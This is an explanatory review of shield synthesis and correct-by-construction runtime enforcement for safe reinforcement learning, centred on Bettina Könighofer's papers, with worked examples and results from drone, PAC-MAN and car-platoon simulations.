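# Bettina Könighofer on correct-by-construction runtime enforcement in AI

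## The two overviews and where shielding fits among safety methods

Runtime enforcement is a technique from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to prove how hardware and software will behave. A runtime enforcer watches a running system and changes its behaviour when the system would otherwise break a formal rule. Some enforcers are correct by construction, which means an algorithm computes them from the rule and a model of the system's surroundings in a way that guarantees they satisfy the rule on that model. A shield is an enforcer of this kind that blocks or replaces only unsafe actions. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues), released as a preprint in August 2017 and presented at the AI conference AAAI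 in 2018, then put a shield around an AI system that learns by trial and error.

Bettina Könighofer, a co-author of both papers, received her doctorate from Graz University of Technology in Austria in 2020 and is now an assistant professor there, working on formal methods and machine learning. She writes on her staff page that her main research question is how to prove correctness for systems that are too complex for formal verification.

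She has also co-written two overviews of the field. The earlier one, *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), with Florian Lorber, Nils Jansen and Roderick Bloem, summarises three types of shield, which differ in the language used for their rules. Deterministic shields enforce rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Probabilistic shields use rules written in a probabilistic temporal logic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built one by computing the probabilities attached to critical decisions. Timed shields use rules expressed as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) developed them for real-time systems in *It's Time to Play Safe*.

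*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), the later overview, has a wider scope. In this book chapter, Könighofer, Bloem, Rüdiger Ehlers and Christian Pek compare enforcers from many research groups and divide the field by the kind of system. A discrete system has a finite number of states and actions, as in a board game. In a continuous system, such as a robot arm or a car, position, speed and time vary smoothly. An ideal enforcer allows every action compatible with staying safe, but for continuous systems it is in general impossible to compute, so designers simplify the physics or forbid some harmless actions too. The chapter also compares enforcement with other ways people try to make learning systems safe.

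### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and its environment, which is everything that responds to the agent, returns a new state and a number, the reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

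The agent learns by exploring, which is dangerous because it means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. If a delivery drone starts out knowing nothing about buildings, a penalty for crashing teaches it to avoid them only after it has hit one. Könighofer and colleagues single out model-free RL, in which the agent never builds a model of its environment. This approach scales well to hard tasks, but the agent must try many unsafe actions before it learns that they are unsafe. Training does not guarantee safety either. Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action.

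"Unsafe" needs a definition that a computer can check. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Once the bad event has occurred, nothing that follows can repair the record. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and the less obvious one of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. In LTL, G stands for "always" and X for "at the next step", so with steps of one second the valve rule reads

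G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

A safety property can require that if a valve is closed now and open at the next step, it stays open for the two steps after that. Deadlines are also safety properties, because a drone that must arrive within 30 minutes has visibly failed if it hasn't arrived by then. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite flight can prove that the drone will never arrive.

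A shield also needs a model of the environment, but this model can be much smaller than the environment. The 2025 review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommends leaving out whatever has no bearing on safety. For a drone that must avoid buildings, the model can omit the temperature and the delivery address, even though the agent may need the address to do its job well. This is why it can be possible to compute a shield for a task whose best policy is far too hard to compute with the same mathematical methods.

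### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses an action, by giving it a list of safe ones (a pre-shield), or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice (a post-shield). The practical trade-off is between how easy the shield is to install and how much it interferes with learning.

Some popular learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A pre-shield is simple to add to these versions, and the learner still chooses among the safe actions. Adding one to an algorithm without a masked version can be hard. A post-shield works with almost any agent because it overwrites the agent's output. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it even works on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and that the agent needs no information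 about the shield.

When a shield overwrites an agent's action, it can be unclear which action should get the reward. Suppose a drone's agent chooses "north", the shield substitutes "east", and a reward arrives. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent credit "east", the action the drone flew, and consider two ways to treat "north". The agent can record a punishment for "north" and so learn to avoid it without crashing. Or it can give "north" the same reward as "east", in which case it may keep choosing "north" indefinitely, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing it. Under both treatments the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose, which conflicts with the second treatment. The review also warns that a crude post-shield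 can slow exploration, and suggests substituting an action close to the original. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can take the next one on the list.

An outside survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classifies the methods in nearly the same way but uses different names. Its "action masking" is pre-shielding. It divides the methods that correct an action after the agent chooses it into replacement, which substitutes some safe action, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

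### Methods that learn safety from data

Most work on making machine learning safer does not use an enforcer. Könighofer and colleagues sort this work into three groups and find the same gap in each.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to show engineers when a system's output is a guess. One common technique trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The authors object that the estimates are themselves unreliable, since a perfect one would require infinitely many data samples. A second cluster of methods tries to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some of these inputs can be detected because the system's predictions vary widely. Others produce a narrow, confident and wrong answer, and detecting them often takes extra data or expert knowledge that may not be available for a given application. The third cluster covers robustness, which aims at good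 behaviour on new inputs, and interpretability, which aims to show people how the system reached a decision. The authors know of no automated way to check that a system generalises well enough never to produce an unsafe output.

They conclude that these approaches improve safety but provide neither strict nor even probabilistic guarantees. Like testing, the approaches can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. This conclusion, from 2022, is sweeping, since their list includes the verification of neural networks' robustness, which can prove that small changes to a given input don't change the output. The conclusion is much easier to defend if it is limited to how a whole system behaves over time in surroundings that react to it, which such a proof does not cover.

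### Looking back and looking ahead

Enforcers differ in what information they use. Classical enforcers check the trace, the record of events so far, and step in only when the next event would break the rule. This can be too late for a learning system in the physical world.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. Suppose the rule is that it must never touch the wall ahead. If the car is 10 metres from the wall and still travelling at that speed, it has not broken the rule, so an enforcer that looks only at the trace would not intervene. But the car can no longer avoid a collision, and full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 8.7 metres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anyone could detect an abnormal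 condition such as falling.

Game-based enforcers deal with this by treating safety as a game in which the agent tries to stay out of unsafe states whatever the environment does. The states from which it can succeed form the winning region. The car at 10 metres is already outside that region, and the enforcer has to forbid the earlier action that would take it out. If the car's controller decides ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between decisions, so anything other than braking becomes unsafe once the wall is closer than 16.5 metres.

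Könighofer and colleagues write that the older approach of judging the trace alone makes sense for most software. Real environments behave only in certain ways, so it often does not matter that the environment could in theory force a violation. A game-based enforcer, which looks ahead, needs information about what the environment can do. It also has to respond immediately, because traffic does not stop while it calculates, and how far ahead it must look may not be clear beforehand. An enforcer that assumes the worst case will sometimes forbid an action that would have turned out fine.

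### Three ways to bring a rule into training

The three main ways to build a safety rule into RL are to block actions, change the reward, or add a separate cost with a limit. They differ most in when the protection starts.

| Method | What it changes | Safety during training | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | The actions that reach the environment | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, as long as the shield stays on |
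| Reward shaping | The reward | No, unless something else restricts exploration | Lowest achievable risk, no strict guarantee |
| Constrained optimisation | Adds a cost signal with a limit | No, unless a safety model restricts exploration | The optimal policy keeps to the limit |

Reward shaping, in the form that Könighofer and colleagues discuss, begins with an LTL formula. An algorithm converts the formula into an automaton that tracks how far the agent has obeyed it, then assigns rewards based on the automaton's current state. An agent that learns to maximise these rewards also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. However, this result applies only at the end of training. During training, the agent learns about violations by committing them, and even the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula may be less than one.

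Constrained optimisation measures performance and safety separately. Besides the reward, the environment emits a cost whenever something undesirable happens, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, individual accidents can still happen. It also applies only to the finished policy, so this method too gives no guarantee during learning. The 2022 chapter describes an extension by Thiago Simão and colleagues that closes this gap. They give the learner a model of just the safety-relevant part of the environment, much like the model a shield starts from, and use it to restrict exploration so that the agent learns without breaking the constraints.

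The methods can also be combined. A shield can block unsafe actions and also lower the agent's reward for risky ones, so that the agent learns to act more safely while the shield protects it.

### Checking the proposal

Könighofer's own case for enforcement concerns the amount of work. She told Baustädter (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview that Graz University of Technology published in April, that with a shield "the entire system does not have to be verified". The learned system makes a suggestion, and the shield works out whether that one suggestion is safe. (The interview dates the idea to a doctoral thesis of 2018, which fits neither the preprint of 2017 nor the doctorate of 2020.)

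The argument is strong because verifying the learner directly is close to hopeless. Its behaviour changes as it trains and is often partly random, so there is nothing fixed to verify beforehand. Könighofer and colleagues observe that formal methods therefore usually treat the AI system as a black box whose actions might be hostile. A guarantee that holds under that assumption applies to any learner, whether it is good, bad or halfway through training. The method also doesn't depend on what proposes the actions. At one point in the 2017 journal article *Shield synthesis*, the actions to be corrected come from a human operator planning drone missions.

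Checking only each suggestion still takes a lot of computation. A shield computed in advance must record whether each action is allowed in every state the system can reach, since the agent might suggest any action. Baustädter says even a small, well-defined drone course has billions of states. Some shields do the analysis during operation, between decisions, but the version in the 2022 chapter has no upper bound on how long that takes.

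Safety therefore depends on the model of the environment rather than on the learner. Where no such model exists, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provable methods do not apply and only unproven ones are left. In *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, a July lecture in Brussels, Könighofer (2026) called the availability of an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. For that, the drone still depends on detectors of unfamiliar inputs and the other data-driven methods, which offer no guarantee.

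## What is proved about shields and other enforcers

Most proofs in this field depend on a model of the environment. The strongest results show that, if the model is correct, a shielded agent never breaks its safety rule, however little it has learned. The guarantees are weaker when the model includes probabilities. No algorithm can compute the ideal enforcer for every system that moves continuously.

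### Shields for the worst case

In a safety game, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows. The game does not use probabilities, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and co-authors work through a drone on a grid, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. Buildings fill cells 5A and 5B, and a southwest wind may push the drone off course. If the drone flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B or, when the wind catches it, the building at 5B. If it flies east, it hits one of the two buildings either way. Both actions can end in a crash, so 4A is dangerous even though nothing has gone wrong there yet. (The example considers only north and east. If the drone could reliably retreat west to a safe cell, 4A would be safe too, because one dependable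 way out is enough.)

An algorithm finds all the dangerous states by working backwards from the crashes:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one outcome already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Cell 4A joins the set in the first round. If 4B also joins, 3A follows in the next round, because the wind can carry the drone from 3A to 4B whether it flies north or east. When the set stops growing, it has reached a fixpoint. The remaining states form the winning region, and in each of them the shield allows exactly those actions whose every outcome stays inside the region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph, which may be enormous.

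Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at two litres a second add six litres, so opening at 94 could fill the tank before the valve is allowed to close.

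They prove that such a shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It is correct because the algorithm adds any state without a reliably safe action to the dangerous states, so every state in the winning region has at least one such action. An agent that starts in the region therefore always has a permitted action, and no permitted action can take it outside the region.

To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues construct, for each action the shield blocks, an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, but in which the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would not be safe in that environment. Engineers therefore need a more precise model, rather than a better algorithm, to block fewer actions.

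The model must include everything the real environment can do. It may also include things that never happen, but the shield then blocks some harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues write this condition into the game by making the agent win automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, and the guarantee lapses at that moment. If the tank's inflow could reach three litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could bring the level to 102.

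### Shields that tolerate some risk

Sometimes the winning region is empty or does not include the starting state. This can happen when a sensor might fail at any moment, because in a worst-case model it can fail every time. Könighofer and co-authors consider such a model too pessimistic to be useful, but they also consider it too optimistic to assume that sensors never fail. A probabilistic shield instead uses an MDP that gives each failure a probability.

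This shield looks only a fixed number of steps, h, ahead because even a tiny recurring risk becomes nearly certain over unlimited time. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance per step becomes a more than 99% chance over 5,000 steps. The designer might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) give another reason for a short horizon in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They learn their model from data, and its errors accumulate as the shield looks further ahead.

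Let Vₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe, and V₀(s) = 0 for every other state. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P:

Rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′)

For a state that is not yet unsafe, Vₕ(s) is the smallest of these risks over all actions. The shield allows an action if Rₕ(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. The computing time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

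Suppose that when the drone flies north from 4A, the wind pushes it into the building at 5B with probability 0.05. If 4B adds no risk, the risk of flying north is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A shield with ε = 0.03 blocks the action, and one with ε = 0.05 just allows it. If 4B carried a risk of 0.02, the total would be 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069, and both shields would block the action.

A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, so the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action available. Jansen and colleagues avoid this problem with a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has a permitted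 action.

The relative threshold does not limit the absolute risk, however. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows risks up to 4%, but if the safest carries 40%, it allows up to 80%. If a risk-free action exists, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk.

### How permitted risks add up

Rₕ(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after action a, which a learning agent may not do. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability even though the shield approved each one.

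*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a shield lets an agent exceed the risk limit. At each of four steps, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total risk over the four steps to 0.1, so a policy that satisfies it can choose B for certain only once. But the shield allows B every time, because the agent could still choose A at every later step. An agent that always picks B reaches disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

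Könighofer and co-authors accept this weakness because they see problems with the alternatives. A shield could keep count of past risks and refuse B on that basis, but they object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. A shield could also refuse B from the start, but in general this can block every action, even where safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues object similarly to assuming that the agent will always choose the worst action later.

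The objection about past dangers has some merit. An agent that has survived three risky steps is in no more danger now than one that took none. But if the requirement is that at most one flight in ten may crash, past risks matter because they have used up part of that allowance. For a shield of this type, ε limits the risk of each decision, assuming the agent behaves well afterwards, so a safety engineer could not report ε as the mission's failure rate.

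Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do bound the total. They note that the earlier probabilistic shields come with no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and can violate safety in practice. Their shield attaches a risk budget q to the current state, starting at the overall limit p. Along with an action, the agent chooses a budget q(s′) for each state that might come next. Those budgets must satisfy two conditions:

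- Their average, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no more than the current budget q.
- No state gets a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. If the agent chooses B, the disaster state uses 0.1 × 1, the whole budget. This leaves zero for the state in which the agent survives, so the agent can only choose A from then on. If the agent chooses A first, it keeps the full 0.1 for later. With a starting budget of 0.2, an agent that survives one B has (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 left, enough to choose B once more.

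Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses its action from the current state and budget reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, however long it runs. They also prove that the best such policy earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. This second result requires the exact minimum risks. With approximate risks, the reward approaches the optimum as the approximation improves, provided some policy has a total risk strictly below p. The approximate risks must also never be lower than the true risks. The usual method, which repeats the risk calculation until the numbers settle, approaches the true risk from below and would make the shield allow too much risk, so the researchers use variants that produce upper bounds.

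The construction requires a finite MDP and known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. Its creators call this a strong assumption. Adding budgets also enlarges the problem and can slow learning. The limit applies to each run separately, so at p = 0.01 a thousand training runs could still include about ten violations. Still, the result rebuts much of the case for tolerating accumulated risk, because a shield can track past risks and preserve the best achievable reward, at least where the safety model is small enough.

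Later work relaxes the need for known probabilities, but its guarantees depend on other conditions. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and the theory covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their method estimates the probabilities while the agent explores, so exploration has to be balanced against safety while the estimates are still poor.

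### Rules about time

LTL measures time in steps, which makes rules about seconds awkward to express. A timed automaton has clocks that run continuously and that transitions can test or reset to zero. In Bloem and colleagues' light-switch example, the light must stay on for one to five time units once it is switched on, and must blink at least once every three time units while it is off.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, but the solver groups them into zones, sets of clock readings that satisfy the same constraints. It can then solve a safety game much as before, except that waiting also counts as a move. A system can break a rule by doing nothing, so the shield has to step in at the last moment before further delay would leave the winning region. It may overrule a system that was about to act correctly, because it cannot detect an action before it happens. Bloem and colleagues prove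 that, apart from this case, their post-shield never changes the output of a system that is behaving correctly. A timed pre-shield avoids the problem by including "wait" in its list of permitted actions and removing it when the deadline arrives.

Some of their shields also guarantee recovery: after correcting an error, the shield eventually hands control back to the system and stops intervening. A stronger version guarantees this within a fixed time T. Handing back control is hard because the shield observes only the system's outputs, so it can't directly determine the system's state after an error. The system may have reset a clock by mistake, or jumped to the wrong part of its program. The shield therefore tracks a set of hypotheses, called fault models, and drops any that are inconsistent with the system's later behaviour. It hands back control once all the remaining hypotheses match its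 own record of the state.

The recovery guarantee assumes that the system makes a single, temporary error and that one of the fault models describes it. This suits a well-tested controller that occasionally fails much better than a half-trained agent, which may make unsafe choices repeatedly. The safety guarantee does not depend on this assumption, and the car-platoon experiments use the basic timed shield without recovery. Recovery is impossible if an error changes a clock that the system never resets, because the states of the shield and the system can then never match again. Covering every possible error of a given type can take an exponential number of fault models.

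### Continuous and hybrid systems

Hybrid systems combine continuous change with discrete jumps, as in a car whose position and speed vary continuously while its gearbox jumps between gears. Könighofer and colleagues call the ideal enforcer maximally permissive, and explain that computing it for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every such system. Computing it requires determining, for every state, whether the agent can stay safe from there. Even whether a hybrid system can reach a given state is undecidable in general. The continuous variables can serve as a computer's memory, so an algorithm that could always decide reachability could also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

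This does not rule out exact answers for particular systems. For a car braking towards a wall, the formula for stopping distance gives one.

The 2022 chapter's example of simpler dynamics is work by Goorden and colleagues on storm water ponds. The discrete part of their model depends only on clocks, so algorithms for timed automata can compute a maximally permissive controller. A learning agent then optimises within that controller's limits. Perkins and Barto instead simplify the agent's choices by letting it switch only between control laws known to be safe in any order.

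Cheng and colleagues use control barrier functions, which suit more complicated motion. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive inside a safe region, and the enforcer forbids actions that would push the number below zero. Cheng and colleagues choose affine functions, whose boundaries are straight lines or flat planes. Affine functions are easy to compute but forbid more actions than safety requires.

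The braking car, which needs 15 metres to stop from its top speed of 15 metres per second, shows how cautious this can make an enforcer. Suppose the boundary has to be a straight line, so that the required distance is k times the speed. At top speed the car gets 15 metres closer to the wall each second, while braking at 7.5 metres per second squared reduces the required distance by 7.5k metres each second. The car can stay behind the line only if k is at least 2, so the enforcer requires 30 metres when 15 would be enough.

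Fisac and colleagues mathematically define the exact set of states in which a controller can keep the system safe, then approximate it numerically when the dynamics are complex. In principle this gives the least restrictive enforcer, but the approximation makes it more restrictive. Their method also measures disturbances such as wind during operation and relaxes the limits when conditions are calm. A sudden increase in the disturbance can then make the system temporarily unsafe.

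Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control relies on a machine-checked proof that certain actions are safe. A monitor restricts the learner to those actions as long as the environment behaves like the model used in the proof. When the environment deviates from the model, the learner may try any action, including unsafe ones, because the proof no longer applies and the approved actions may be the wrong response. The learner can also receive a signal that guides it back towards states the model covers, which makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

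Of these approaches, control barrier functions seem the most practical when an enforcer must react quickly and some loss of performance is acceptable. Fisac and colleagues' sets are more attractive when space is tight and the system has few enough variables to compute them. All the approaches need some knowledge of the dynamics. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, if the dynamics are completely unknown, no enforcer can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

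### When learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a shield does not prevent a learning algorithm from settling on a good policy, even though the shield changes the consequences of the agent's actions. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. Any algorithm that converges on all MDPs must therefore converge on this one. It learns the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

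The convergence argument requires the shield to respond in the same way throughout training. If a post-shield picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities may depend on the situation but must not change over time. The agent must generally also be able to observe the shield's state, even though a post-shield can keep an agent safe without the agent knowing about it. In the water tank, for example, the effect of choosing "close" depends on how long the valve has been open, which the agent cannot tell from the water level alone. The agent needs no extra information if the shield enforces a simple rule such as "never enter this cell", because the environment's current state already contains everything the shield uses.

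The argument shows only that a learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee keeps it when a shield is added. Basic Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action and adjusts its learning rate suitably. Deep Q-learning replaces the stored values with a neural network and has no comparable general guarantee, with or without a shield.

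The proof also doesn't cover shields that change during training. Jansen and colleagues propose loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it again afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues have to recompute theirs as the estimated probabilities improve. In both cases the agent is learning in an MDP that keeps changing, and the proof applies only once the shield stays fixed.

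## What simulation experiments found

Simulations measure how fast a shielded agent learns and how much reward it receives, which a safety proof does not establish. In most of the published simulations, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones. But in a study of car platoons, agents that trained with a shield received less reward than agents that got the shield only after training. Most of these tests ran in simulators that the shield's model described accurately, so they are weak evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

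### Two drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations in which an agent steers a delivery drone across a grid. The agent learns by masked proximal policy optimisation with default settings, and the tool TEMPEST computes the pre-shields. The agent receives a reward for reaching its destination, a penalty for each crash and a small penalty for every step.

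In the first demonstration, a drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes the second drone is always trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. Könighofer and co-authors averaged the learning curves over five runs of about 120,000 steps each. The shielded agent never crashed. The unshielded agent crashed many times (the chart of its cumulative crashes has a scale that goes up to 1,500) before it learned to avoid collisions and earn a similar reward. The shielded agent reached that reward in a fraction of the time. The shield handles the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone, from the start.

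In the second demonstration the danger is wind, which has its own direction in each cell and displaces the drone that way with a probability of 5%. The shields use a 20-step lookahead and a risk threshold ε of 0.00, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε at 0.00, it flew all the way around them.

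Crashes became rarer as ε fell, but the agent learned faster and earned more reward with the two shields that permitted some risk than with no shield or the shield that permitted no risk. Könighofer and co-authors explain that these two shields rule out the riskiest routes, so the agent has less to search, but still leave it most of its freedom to choose a path.

A gust has a probability of 0.05, so the 0.03 shield blocks any action that a single gust would turn into a crash, while the 0.05 shield may allow it. A crash that takes two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which both shields allow. The zero-risk shield does not, which is presumably why its agent had to take the longer route. The ranking also depends on the penalties the designers set for crashes and extra steps. With a heavy enough crash penalty, the longer route would have scored best.

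### Faster learning in earlier experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues had reported similar gains in 2018, on problems small enough that computing each shield took less than seven seconds. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order without crashing. The team compared a shielded learner with two unshielded ones, one of which received a larger penalty for unsafe actions. The shielded learner tended to learn faster and was the only one that never had negative rewards, so increasing the penalty did not work as well as shielding.

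In another simulation, a car used distance sensors and a deep Q-network to learn to drive clockwise round a block. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster, whereas without one it was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the water tank, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. The last test was a small maze based on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player must visit every square without meeting a ghost. The shielded agent cleared it from the first episode, because a player that no ghost can catch only has to keep moving until it has visited every square.

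Jansen and colleagues made the game harder, with up to four ghosts and a probabilistic shield that looked ten steps ahead. The player gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost one point per step and 500 for being caught. Over 300 training episodes in a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In larger mazes, it raised the share from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the win rate was 0.00 with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from encircling the player. The shield still raised the average score there from −129 to 340. Since the player lost 500 points when caught, it must have collected roughly 84 dots or more per game with the shield.

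The second task was a warehouse where forklifts collect packages and can collide in narrow corridors, especially near the exit. The researchers varied the number of crossings the shield covered, starting with those closest to the exit. The forklift completed 16% of its episodes successfully with no shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Covering more than eight made little difference. A designer who knows where the danger is can therefore get most of the benefit from a partial shield, which takes much less computation.

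The unshielded learners in these two tasks were weak baselines. The PAC-MAN player observed only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. Jansen and colleagues call the resulting policies "basic reflex controllers". The shield gave ten steps of foresight to a learner that had almost none, so a better learner would probably have gained less. Jansen and colleagues also state in the abstract of their 2020 conference paper that shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". Scores and win rates over a fixed 300 episodes do not measure this, because they do not show how long the unshielded agent would have taken to catch up.

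### When a shield costs reward

In the car-platoon experiment by Bloem and colleagues, an agent controls the cars that follow a leader and tries to keep the total distance between them small. A gap of 5 metres or less counts as a crash. Every car can brake or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and has a top speed of 20 metres per second, and the leader picks its acceleration at random. The researchers tested the agent with no shield, with a post-shield added after training, and with a post-shield throughout.

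| Cars | Crashes without a shield, in 1,000 runs | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield after training only | Reward, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded platoon crashed. Adding a shield to a finished controller raised the reward with two or ten cars, where the controller crashed often, because a crash ends the run. With four cars, where crashes were rare, adding a shield cut the reward by more than a third. The caption of the original table gives 10,000 runs, but the average times before a crash fit only the 1,000 given in the text.

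Bloem and colleagues attribute the low reward during shielded training to the leader's random behaviour. The leader hardly ever accelerates to top speed and then brakes to a standstill, so an unshielded agent can follow closely and usually avoid a collision. The shield has to keep enough distance to be safe even in that case. The reward in this simulator therefore understates the value of the shield's protection against this rare event.

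Training behind the shield gave a worse result than adding it later at every platoon size, which is harder to explain. Bloem and colleagues call for more experiments. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers two possible reasons: visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise, and a post-shield's corrections can disturb learning. Either would fit the platoon results, but nobody has isolated the effect of either one there.

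How a shield passes on its corrections also affects what the agent learns. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, Alshiekh and colleagues compared an unshielded agent with four shielded ones. The shielded agents submitted either one action or a ranked list of three, and were either penalized or not when the shield corrected them. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path.

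Shields speed up learning mainly when accidents are frequent and cut episodes short, because preventing accidents lets the agent spend more of its training in states worth learning about. The 2025 review adds that the effect is strongest when rewards are sparse, and that the reward function can be simpler when the agent no longer has to learn the safety rule from it. Shields slow learning or lower the reward when risky behaviour is rewarded and seldom penalised in the simulator, or when a cautious model rules out good routes.

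### How well the shields' models matched the simulators

The significance of zero crashes depends on how the researchers obtained the shield's model. In the drone demonstrations, the shields use the same grid and wind as the simulation. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the model behind their grid-world shields as precise, and their simulated water tank stays within the inflow and outflow limits that its shield assumes. Bloem and colleagues took the models for both the platoon task and its shield from an earlier case study. In all of these experiments, the proofs already rule out violations of an absolute safety rule, so a run without violations confirms that the software computed the shield correctly, but not that the shield would protect a drone in stronger gusts than the model allows or a car with worn brakes. The 2018 self-driving car experiment is a slightly better test, because a finite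 model had to cover a car that could turn by any angle up to 7.5 degrees at each step.

The PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments are closer to the situation of an engineer who doesn't know the environment exactly. Jansen and colleagues watched the ghosts and forklifts in small arenas and counted how often each took a given turn, depending on roughly where the player was (near or far, north or south). They then reused those frequencies in larger arenas. The shield helped a great deal even with this rough model, but in the smallest maze the player still lost 16% of its games. Those losses may come from errors in the model, the ten-step horizon, or the risks that the shield permits on purpose, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

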